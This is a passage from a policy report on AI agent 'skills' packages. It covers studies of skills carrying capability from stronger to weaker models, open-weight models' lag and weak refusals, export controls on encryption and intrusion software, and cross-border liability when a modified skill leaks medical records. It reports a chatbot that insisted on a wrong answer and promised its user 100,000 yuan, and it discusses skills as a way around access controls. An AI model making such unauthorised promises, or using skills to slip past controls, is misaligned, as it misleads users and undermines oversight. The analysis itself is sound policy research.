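Results differ greatly for other pairs of models. Skills close only about 12% of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and the same unassisted GPT-5.5. GLM 5.1, from Z.ai, starts 18.8 points behind GPT-5.5 and gains 25.7 with skills, which puts it ahead. Even when average scores are similar, the weaker model with skills may pass tasks that the stronger one fails, and vice versa.

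These models are no longer among the best. Chalef, Evans and colleagues tested newer ones in November for *Learning by Doing* (2026). They work for Zep AI, which sells a service that turns records of agents' work into skills, so they had an interest in good results. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted a set of tasks, and the service wrote skills from its successful runs. Three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without those skills. All three did better with them in every test, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

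On a set of tasks simulating customer service at a bank, the skill package raised the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its highest effort setting, from 46.4% to 52.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 57.2% without skills, so the package closed 6.4 of the 10.8 points between them, or about 59% of the gap. That share is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 12.9 points.

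Across the three cheaper models, almost all of the gain on the bank tasks came on tasks Opus 5.5 could already do. They gained 17 points on tasks it had solved in all four attempts and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. Some skills also contained the names of hidden tools that an agent would otherwise have had to look up. So the experiment mostly measured how well a cheaper model can repeat a solution a better one has found.

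That is still a problem for controls on access. A company with lawful access to a restricted model could have it solve a thousand routine tasks, turn the solutions into skills and publish them. Anyone could then run them on DeepSeek. The effect resembles distillation, but nobody has to train anything, and cutting off access to the restricted model later would not recall the skills. The method suits work that recurs in much the same form, but offers little to someone who needs a model for unsolved problems.

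Some evidence suggests that skills also help with new tasks. Chalef and colleagues made skills from runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in a simulated household. In rooms the model had not encountered, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the prompt already contained a worked example of the right kind of task, they raised it only from 74.6% to 82.8%, so an ordinary example can provide much of the same benefit.

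Packages can therefore substitute for a better model on known, repeatable procedures, if someone has found or made the right skill. These experiments don't support the claim that an open-weight model with enough skills matches a controlled model in general.

### Whether a skill for one model helps another

*SkillRevise* (2026) took 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and tested four other models on them using the skills made with GPT-5.5. It also tested each model with skills revised to suit that model.

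| Model | Solved with no skill | With GPT-5.5's skill | With a skill revised for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 57 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 of 57 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 of 57 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 of 57 | 11 | 26 |

Every model gained from the borrowed skill, though Kimi solved only three more tasks. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports larger and more even gains. Skills developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the scores of six other models by about 35 to 44 points on an earlier set of SkillsBench tasks. Skills from a weaker model can also help a stronger one. In one test in *WikiSkill* (2026), skills from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights slightly lowered its own score but raised the score of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model from 42.1% to 52.9%.

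Weak models often can't follow the instructions they receive. Yang, Wang and colleagues selected 103 combinations of task and skill in which the skill made a difference. With the skills, the strongest models gained an average of 29.2 points and the weakest gained 1.2. Part of this gap comes from the selection, since the team chose most of the combinations because they showed such a gap. It is more telling that 86% of the weak models' failed runs broke a requirement already stated in the skill.

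Three weak models gained between 5.1 and 14.1 points when the team had Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, rewrite the skills in a form that weaker models could follow. The weakest, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, still scored only 0.17 out of 1. Someone who copies a foreign skill can therefore adapt it to a cheaper model without much expertise, but the model must still be able to carry out the steps.

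Hard problems show a similar limit. *Stargazer* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fit models to astronomical data, tested a skill based on Claude Opus 4.6's successes with easy problems. The skill raised the pass rate on easy problems for three of four models, by up to 28.3 points, mainly because agents finished within their budget. On hard problems, scores for matching the correct answer stayed below 33%, and some of the weaker models' results got worse.

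### Changing the harness

Harnesses seem to matter less than their makers' advertising suggests. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent on real programming problems. They also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest problems, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

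There were exceptions, which depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Costs differed more between harnesses, by a factor of three to four for one model.

Earlier studies found wider differences. In one that Liu and Han cite, the scores of five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how fully the researchers had connected it to the benchmark, so part of the spread comes from the set-up.

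The model also mattered more than the harness in two larger comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the harness 0.3%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

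All of these studies compare one working harness with another, so they don't measure the value of having a harness, which is very large. But good harnesses are easy to replace, so a government that kept one of them from foreign programmers would achieve little. The know-how that Beijing kept from Meta in the Manus case may be scarcer, because Manus was a general-purpose agent and most of these tests concern programming.

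The harness makes more difference when a model has skills. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of SkillsBench tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, although its scores in the two harnesses were less than a percentage point apart without them. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with skills in OpenHands and in OpenAI's own Codex.

### How far behind open-weight models are

What a package can do without anyone's supervision depends on the best model a person can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using its own index of general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January.

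The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put it at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put them four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

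A package usually works better on a closed model, but the model's maker can refuse the request or close the account, and a government can cut off access, as Commerce did in June. On an open-weight model, the same package performs a few months behind the best, and nobody can withdraw the model. Open-weight models are also less dependable at refusing harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

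Packages can also shorten the delay that a control creates. If open-weight models normally reach a certain level six months after closed ones, and ability grows fairly steadily, a package that closes half the gap in ability cuts the delay to about three months. If a skill can capture a procedure almost completely, there may be hardly any delay left for that procedure.

### Dangerous abilities

These gains don't measure danger, because the experiments mostly test ordinary work. SkillsBench has only seven cybersecurity tasks, and they include defensive work such as detecting intrusions. An 18.9-point gain there doesn't show that a skill would improve an agent's ability to attack a network by the same amount.

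Some of the results are still worrying. Skills helped most in natural science, where success often depends on specialised procedures. Many hazardous tasks probably depend on them too. A skill could also let its user work without knowing the field, provided the model could follow the skill and didn't refuse.

Other results suggest limits to what skills can add. They added almost nothing on bank tasks that the stronger model had never solved, and little on hard problems in astronomy. Weak models failed even when the skill stated what to do. If the same holds in hazardous fields, packages would spread known methods to more people much more readily than they would create new abilities. Controls on the strongest models would then still delay new methods of attack, but do less to contain methods already written down.

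An institute such as AISI could test this directly by running its existing cyber evaluations, under secure conditions, on an open-weight model with and without packages. It would also need to test a stronger closed model both ways, to tell whether the package can substitute for a better model or merely improves every agent that uses it.

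## Whether border controls can hold published text and code

If packages mainly spread methods that somebody has already written down, a government that wants to contain those methods has to control text and code. Governments have tried this with mixed results, and many people think it is hopeless because anyone can send a small file abroad in seconds. A government may want to stop an author from publishing, slow a file's spread, remove existing copies, or punish a firm that officials can find, and it may succeed at one of these and fail at the rest.

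### Encryption before and after 2000

For decades after the Second World War, the US government classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department licence for each product and customer, and getting one could take months.

In the 1970s, academics began to publish important work on encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted control over their papers. Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the agency hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily show their papers to the NSA.

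Export licences were much more effective. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version to Americans and a weak one to foreigners cost extra and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so many companies sold weak encryption to everyone. The government thus reduced the use of strong encryption inside the United States without any law against it.

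Under a 1992 deal, companies could get quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Keys of 40 bits were weak enough that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Trying all the 56-bit keys would have taken the same machine 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or about 5,500 years.

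Individuals were harder to control. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated the case for over a year, then dropped it. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government didn't challenge it.

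In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), justified controls on encryption software by citing its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. It also let officials keep the controls even if foreign companies sold comparable products.

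Many foreign companies developed encryption products despite US export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption methods. Americans for Computer Privacy, which opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey. The count also doesn't show how many people used the products, but the survey quotes a government advisory committee on one that sold well. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and in about four years it had taken half of the European internet banking market.

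The Commerce Department relented in January 2000, when its Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule allowed exports of encryption of any strength to non-government customers, usually after a technical review, except in a few embargoed places. Public source code needed no review, and its author only had to email the bureau the code's web address. Posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

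Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to internet commerce and partly to open-source software. The controls depended on an identifiable manufacturer shipping a finished product, but loose groups of programmers around the world were now writing programs together. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreigners could add it. Even so, Diffie and Landau judge that the policy held back widespread encryption for forty of its fifty years. This is a significant concession from supporters of looser rules, though they also blame technical difficulty and poor marketing for the slow spread.

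The email notice is the closest precedent for a rule on published skills. Encryption was an exception to the general exclusion for published material, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to write another for, say, skills that help agents break into networks. But people who reused the code did not have to send a notice, so officials learned only where it had first appeared. Diffie and Landau saw little point in the requirement, since intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. BIS largely abandoned it in 2021. Under the bureau's *Encryption items*, only public code with "non-standard cryptography" still needs a notice. The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains that this generally means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Criminals would ignore a notice rule for skills, though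 honest authors could comply in a minute.

Products still get more scrutiny than the public code inside them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, a product isn't publicly available just because it uses public code. A company that builds a free encryption library into a paid harness has made a new item and must check the whole product against the export rules.

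### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The encryption controls were largely an American policy. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that share a control list of weapons and dual-use goods, although each member makes its own licensing decisions. Its members include Russia but not China. In 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list, mainly to keep governments from buying software to spy on dissidents.

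*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) sets out the Arrangement's definition of intrusion software. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The Arrangement's list controlled tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

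This two-step design was apparently meant to let researchers exchange samples of malicious software. Bratus and colleagues objected that researchers also need to exchange the recipes and automated tools that the list did control. The definition also fitted ordinary software such as Microsoft's Detours library, which alters the normal course of other programs so that engineers can monitor them or fix security flaws. Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since spying is impossible without that step. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found parallels with older disputes over export controls and concluded that defining a cyber weapon was still a serious problem.

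EU countries began applying the controls at the start of 2015, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2015). The group called the American proposal of that May "a disaster". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments, many warning that the rule could cripple legitimate security research, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members narrowed the controls on tools to "command and control" and similar functions, and exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), came out eight years after the original agreement.

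The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) uses a map of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 to describe how sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. Some countries had never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, and some members enforced its rules loosely. These cases don't show how many sales the controls prevented, but sellers that opened foreign offices to avoid them at least had to spend money to do so.

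### Whether a skill for breaking into networks is covered

A skill built for offensive security could fall under the American version of these controls today, but only if it is private. In the table, the Ohio firm from earlier examples has written several versions of break-in-test, a skill that helps agents test a company's defences.

| Version of break-in-test | Likely status under the intrusion-software controls |
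|---|---|
| Any version that anyone can download from ClawHub | Outside them, because it is published |
| Private, runs a common scanner and lists known flaws | Not covered |
| Private, contains a program that exploits one flaw | Probably not covered, if the program is only intrusion software |
| Private, contains a program for controlling intrusion software on many machines | Covered as software |
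| Private, explains how to develop intrusion software | Covered as technology, unless the exchange is for reporting flaws or responding to an attack |

The third row follows from the two-step design. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities* confirms that the US rule does not control intrusion software itself.

The drafters of the 2013 controls could hardly have expected that someone might use a page of prose to make an agent write a new exploit for each target. The controls cover software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, but the page isn't a program in the usual sense and generates nothing without a model. BIS could argue that the page is technology for developing intrusion software. That argument seems stronger if the page contains real technical methods than if it only describes what a capable model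 should produce.

eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out an exception that allows exports of covered skills to most countries without a licence. The Ohio firm could normally send a covered version to a bank in Shanghai, because banks, insurers and hospitals get favourable treatment. It would need a licence to send the same folder to a Chinese government agency. The exception also wouldn't cover sending it to a private Chinese security company, unless the purpose was to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

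### GitHub and Iran

Sanctions affected GitHub, where many skills first appear, even though no rule addressed the code itself. In July 2019 the Microsoft-owned company restricted accounts in Iran and several other places under US sanctions. Users lost private repositories (project folders visible only to chosen people) and paid services, but Windows Central's *GitHub developers restricted in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, and other regions under U.S. Sanctions* reports that public repositories stayed available.

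GitHub then asked the Treasury Department for a licence to serve Iranians fully. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), this took lawyers and technical teams two years, and they had to prove that people in Iran needed the site. GitHub received the licence in January 2021. GitHub (2022) later welcomed a broader Treasury permission that would let other platforms extend their services to Iranians. A small volunteer-run registry could not have paid for this work, and would probably have blocked the whole country to be safe.

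So the sanctions tightly constrained the company but barely restricted public code. They mainly cut developers off from their own unpublished work. GitHub still says in its current policy that the law bars it from letting some categories of restricted users download private repositories. Restricted users with free individual accounts may instead make those repositories public, for personal communication only, so the restriction could lead a developer to publish a private project to regain access to it.

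GitHub uses internet addresses, payment history and other information, but not nationality, to determine where users are. It has no setting that limits a repository to certain countries, so an author can't publish a public skill on GitHub and keep it out of one country.

### Four kinds of control over a package

A government has almost no chance of stopping the first publication of a skill whose author it doesn't know. The NSA knew which universities worked on encryption, but anyone can write a skill, and officials may not hear of it until it appears on ClawHub. In the United States, they would also face the free-speech rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. A government can still stop its own employees and contractors from publishing, and can require licences for private exports. These powers could matter for the most dangerous skills if most of the people able to write them work for the government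 or its contractors.

Slowing the spread is more realistic, because most people accept defaults. They used whatever encryption came with their browser, and most users will probably take skills from the registry that their harness searches first. If the large registries and harness makers all refused break-in-test, far fewer casual users would run it, though a determined group would still find a copy within a day or so. Foreign companies in the 1990s needed time to build their own encryption products, but skills can be copied. Tencent copied more than 13,000 of them within weeks of OpenClaw's rise in China.

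The value of a short delay depends on the package. If break-in-test exploits a specific flaw, two weeks may be enough for a software company to fix it. If it describes a general method of attack, a two-week delay makes little difference.

None of these controls removed copies once they had spread. The PGP book stayed in libraries, and GitHub left public repositories up. A deletion order or recall notice for a skill would likewise fail to remove altered copies and copies on foreign mirrors whose operators don't cooperate.

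Border controls work best on firms that governments can find. American companies weakened their products for decades to keep their export sales, and GitHub waited two years for permission. Firms can move, as the spyware sellers did, but moving costs money and a large company has a lot to lose. This gives governments some power over companies that sell packages or put them into hosted assistants. A paid skill is also easier to trace than a free one because someone has to receive the money.

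Controls on dangerous skills may be stronger than the comparison with encryption suggests. Banks and software companies fought the encryption rules because they needed the product, and Congress increasingly took their side. No comparable industry needs a skill for stealing passwords. But security companies do need tools for testing networks, and they would probably strongly oppose a vaguely worded rule again, as they did in 2015.

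### Authors beyond a country's reach

American, Chinese and European law all claim some authority over people abroad, but claiming authority is different from being able to enforce it. The example in the table is a student in Nairobi who posts break-in-test under a username and has no money, staff or property in any of the three places.

| | What the law claims abroad | What officials can do about the student |
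|---|---|---|
| United States | Export rules follow unpublished American items anywhere; criminal law covers foreign attacks on American computers | Seek extradition if the student commits a crime; cut off American services if sanctions apply |
| China | The Interim Measures cover foreign AI services offered to the mainland public | Block the website; order Chinese mirrors to delete the skill |
| European Union | The AI Act covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU | Ask internet companies to restrict access to a covered system |

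These claims are less broad than they look, because none of these export and AI rules clearly covers someone who only publishes a skill. Even if all three places changed their laws to cover publishing, they would still need Kenya's help to question the student or collect a fine.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, explains that a firm with large physical assets in a country can lose them if it breaks the law, while digital goods cost little to copy and supply from elsewhere. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and people in Europe could still use the result.

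Governments can respond by extending their laws. After an American court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes US-based companies hand over data wherever they keep it. The law works because Microsoft is in the United States. A similar law about skills would reach GitHub's servers abroad but not the student's laptop. Lancieri and colleagues find that firms evade new rules fairly rarely, partly because they expect governments to respond this way, but someone with no assets abroad has much less reason to worry about such a response.

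Rules that name particular companies or countries can fail to cover even large firms. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties, but the export rules on AI did not restrict the subsidiaries. American chip controls partly address this problem because they take into account where a customer's ultimate parent is based. For other AI services, the Atlantic Council recommends tracking resellers, investors and key staff as well as named firms. That would help with companies that sell packages, but less with individuals, such as students, who give skills away and have no investors.

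### What countries could agree on

Each government can act mainly against sites and firms on its own territory, so it needs other governments to act on theirs. Shared recall notices are probably the easiest place to start. A skill that steals passwords harms users in Shanghai as much as users in Ohio, and neither China nor the United States has to give up control of its own market to pass on a warning.

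American export law should be only a small obstacle. A public notice is published material, and the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, even when the recipient is a foreign government. The exemption doesn't cover controlled software, so an American registry could explain an attack to a Chinese agency but might need a licence to send it the attacker's control program for analysis.

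Common technical standards can spread without a treaty. Hoffman and colleagues describe how experts from around the world worked on encryption standards in the 1990s while their governments argued about exports, and how companies competed to meet them. Skills already have a shared format that Chinese and American harnesses can read. If its maintainers added an enforceable permissions field and a record of each skill's origin, both could travel with a skill to every country. Harness makers would still have to enforce the permissions, and anyone who copied a skill could delete the record of its origin unless registries refused files without one.

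Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another's safety tests. This is harder, because scanners often disagree about the same skill and each government may distrust the other's laboratories. But tests of a text file are easier to repeat than tests of most products that cross borders. Officials in Brussels could rerun a Chinese scan on the identical file and compare the results, though the two sides would first have to agree on which model and harness to use.

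Governments have so far agreed on little about controlling published text and code. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and the EU promised to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration set up no way to recall a file. The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention without a vote in December 2024, but it deals with crimes and the sharing of evidence. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers intrusion tools in detail, but China is not a member.

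Companies and open-source projects have gone further in practice. ClawHub checks its skills with a scanner from Tencent, and the foundation that looks after the skill format has accepted software from Alibaba. These arrangements are voluntary and could end if either government objected. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules in general to stay fragmented, with "occasional bursts of cooperation", because countries see too much at stake to let others write the rules. Sharing warnings about stolen passwords may be an exception, since it gives neither side much of an advantage.

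## Who answers when a copied package does harm

A shared warning can keep a bad skill from harming more people, but it doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. For that, the injured person needs a defendant whom a court can order to pay and whose assets the court can reach. When a package has passed through several countries, the people most to blame are often not the ones who can be made to pay.

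### The wrong Schmidt

Suppose a developer in Texas writes order-history, a skill that emails customers a list of their past purchases. He made it for a shop in a small town, so it finds customers by surname and city, then prompts staff to check the address before it sends the email. He posts it for free under the MIT-0 licence, and a Chinese registry mirrors it. A firm in Singapore takes the copy, deletes the staff check to save time, and sells the altered skill as part of an office assistant. A Berlin company that sells medical supplies online buys the assistant and runs it on its own servers with a Chinese open-weight model.

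Many people in Berlin are called Schmidt. When one of them asks the agent for her orders, it emails her the records of another, Anna Schmidt, including Anna's medical purchases and bank details.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in Texas | That the matching was crude; nothing about the later copies | His own version | Nothing |
| Chinese registry | The skill's text, if anyone read it | Its own listing | Some traffic |
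| Singapore firm | The crude matching and the missing check | The edited skill, the assistant and its updates | The price of the assistant |
| Chinese model maker | How often its model makes mistakes in general | Nothing, once others had downloaded the weights | Nothing from this copy |
| Berlin shop | Its customers' names, and that the agent could send email | The agent's permissions and the choice of model | Savings on staff time |
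| Anna Schmidt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The developer's version was slow but fairly safe. It became dangerous when the Singapore firm removed the check, and the shop could have put one back.

### Which court, and whose law

Anna can sue the shop in Berlin. The Brussels I Regulation, which allocates civil cases among the EU's courts, lets her sue a company where it is based. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets her sue where she lives.

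The other four possible defendants are outside the EU, and Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction over such defendants to each country's own rules. German courts can hear a claim about a wrongful act if the harm occurred in Germany. A Berlin court would probably accept a claim against the Singapore firm, which sold its product there, but it might find the link to the developer or the registry too weak to accept a claim against either.

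The Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies to harm outside a contract. Normally it is the law of the country where the damage occurs. For defective products, it is usually the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. A defendant who could not reasonably have foreseen those sales can have their own country's law applied instead, which might help the Texan.

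But Rome II excludes violations of privacy, and a leak of medical records is probably one. If so, Germany's own choice-of-law rules apply, and they let Anna choose the law of the place where she suffered the harm. She ends up with German law either way, along with the GDPR.

Collecting the money is harder.

| Defendant | How Anna could enforce a Berlin judgment |
|---|---|
| Berlin shop | Through a German bailiff |
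| Singapore firm | Singapore's courts generally require that the firm was present in Germany, agreed to its courts or took part in the case |
| Developer in Texas | Texas courts can refuse if he had too little connection with Germany; she could sue him in Texas instead |
| Chinese registry and model maker | Germany and China have no treaty on this, so she would depend on Chinese courts' view of reciprocity |

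The shop is in a better position against the Singapore firm than Anna is. The shop's contract with the firm can name Berlin's courts as the only ones for disputes, and Singapore and the EU both belong to the 2005 Hague convention, which makes judgments from courts chosen this way enforceable. So the shop would most likely pay Anna, and the firm would then pay the shop.

### What the shop owes Anna

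Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR among the laws that apply when a shop's customer-service agent handles queries and orders. Under that law the shop is the "controller", because it decides why and how to use customers' records. A controller that breaks the rules must compensate people for financial loss and distress, unless it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

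The EU's Court of Justice decided a very similar case that didn't involve AI. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), staff at a German electronics shop gave a customer's credit documents to a man who had jumped the queue, and got them back within half an hour. The court held that the shop has to prove its precautions were adequate, but that one such mistake doesn't prove they were inadequate. It also held that a customer can't claim compensation for fear of misuse if the stranger never learned what the documents said.

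Anna's claim is stronger on both points. The other Schmidt read the email, and the shop had let an agent send medical records without any check, which is a fault in the system rather than one employee's slip. The sum may still be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over personal data, though damages should be higher for medical records.

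The Singapore firm owes her nothing under the GDPR, because it sold the software and never handled the records. If it had hosted the assistant on its own servers, it would have been a "processor", and she could have claimed against it too. Article 25 of the AI Act doesn't help her, because victims can't sue under the Act.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's other main route to compensation is product liability, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the Singapore firm first sold this version of its assistant in October, the 1985 directive applies instead, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it covers software.

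The new directive settles the argument by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user downloads it or reaches it over the internet. But its recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", so the prose in order-history is as hard to classify here as under American export law. That difficulty matters much less once the Singapore firm builds order-history into an assistant, because the assistant as a whole is clearly a product.

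As the manufacturer, the firm is liable for every part of its assistant, including parts it got for free. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well, but the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the Texan isn't liable under it. If he had sold the skill for $5, he might have been liable as a component maker, though he could have argued that his part wasn't defective until the firm changed it.

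The model maker's position is less certain. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service is arguably engaged in commerce. But the directive covers a component only if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration, and here the shop chose the model. If the assistant had downloaded that model by default, the Singapore firm would struggle to deny that it had agreed to the integration.

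When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer liable, so that the injured person has someone in the EU to sue. If a reseller in Munich had brought the assistant into the EU, Anna could sue the reseller as if it had made the product. But the shop downloaded it directly from Singapore for its own use, so there is probably no importer. Anna could then sue the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one. If it doesn't, the directive makes a company that stores and ships the manufacturer's goods liable, but a download doesn't need such a company.

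A bigger problem for Anna is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only to individuals.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends Anna's records to a stranger | No, a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| The leak causes her a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, as an injury to health |
| The agent deletes family photos from her customer account | Yes, though she may have no loss if she can restore them for free |
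| The agent deletes the shop's order database | No, because the shop is a company and uses the data for business |

So the strictest liability rule in the EU doesn't cover a plain leak, which is the most common thing that goes wrong when an agent has access to customer records. Anna has to rely on the GDPR against the shop or prove that somebody else was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

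### Chinese law: fault as the default

If Anna sued the registry in Hangzhou, the Chinese court would also start from German law, because China's statute on foreign-related cases applies the law of the victim's home to invasions of privacy. If the agent had also leaked the records of Mr Wu, another of the shop's customers, who lives in Hangzhou, Chinese law would govern his claim.

His case would fall under the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 September. Its 24 articles create no new law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) classes the Opinions as a policy document, which the court can issue faster than a formal judicial interpretation. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* adds that such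 documents still carry considerable authority in practice.

Article 3 makes fault the default. Unless a statute provides for something stricter, Mr Wu must show that a defendant was at fault, and the judge weighs several factors:

- how and where people use the system, how autonomous it is, and how transparent the technology is
- how serious the risk is and how far it could spread
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
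- how well the user could foresee and control the damage

The Singapore firm does badly on nearly all of these. It made the system more autonomous by removing the check, which the developer had included in the skill as a precaution and the firm could obviously have kept. The shop could foresee that two customers might share a name.

Stricter product liability still applies to some AI products. In *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"), law professor Sun (2026) explains that it covers AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, and that generative AI is different because it mainly outputs information. An agent that sends files or spends money fits neither description well, because it has no physical body but does more than produce text for someone to read.

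### The Hangzhou ruling on false output

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied fault liability rather than strict liability in China's first case about AI "hallucinations", or false output. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a man asked a chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court ruled against him.

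The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, since an AI has no legal personality and the company had never meant to make such an offer. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, because its output has no fixed quality that anyone could inspect. The company therefore owed only reasonable care, which meant strictly controlling illegal content, clearly warning users that answers might be wrong, and taking the usual technical measures for accuracy. The company had met all three duties, and the man had shown no actual loss.

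The ruling protects the Singapore firm less than it might hope. The court excused the chatbot's owner partly because nobody could check every answer to every possible question, but Order-history does one narrow job, and checking an address before sending is easy. A warning on the welcome page that the AI may make mistakes wouldn't help Mr Wu, because he never saw the page. Providers have also lost such cases. The People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology is no exemption card", 2026) mentions one in which a court held the defendant responsible after an AI invented a criminal charge.

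### Ultraman and the hosting of add-ons

The closest Chinese precedent for the registry is a copyright case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A platform in Hangzhou let users upload pictures and train small add-ons (LoRAs) that make an image model draw a particular subject. Some users made an Ultraman add-on that others could use to produce pictures of him. In 2024 two courts held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement, and it had to pay 30,000 yuan. Liang explains that Chinese courts may hold a platform liable if it profits from what users do and fails to take reasonable steps, such as filtering and handling complaints.

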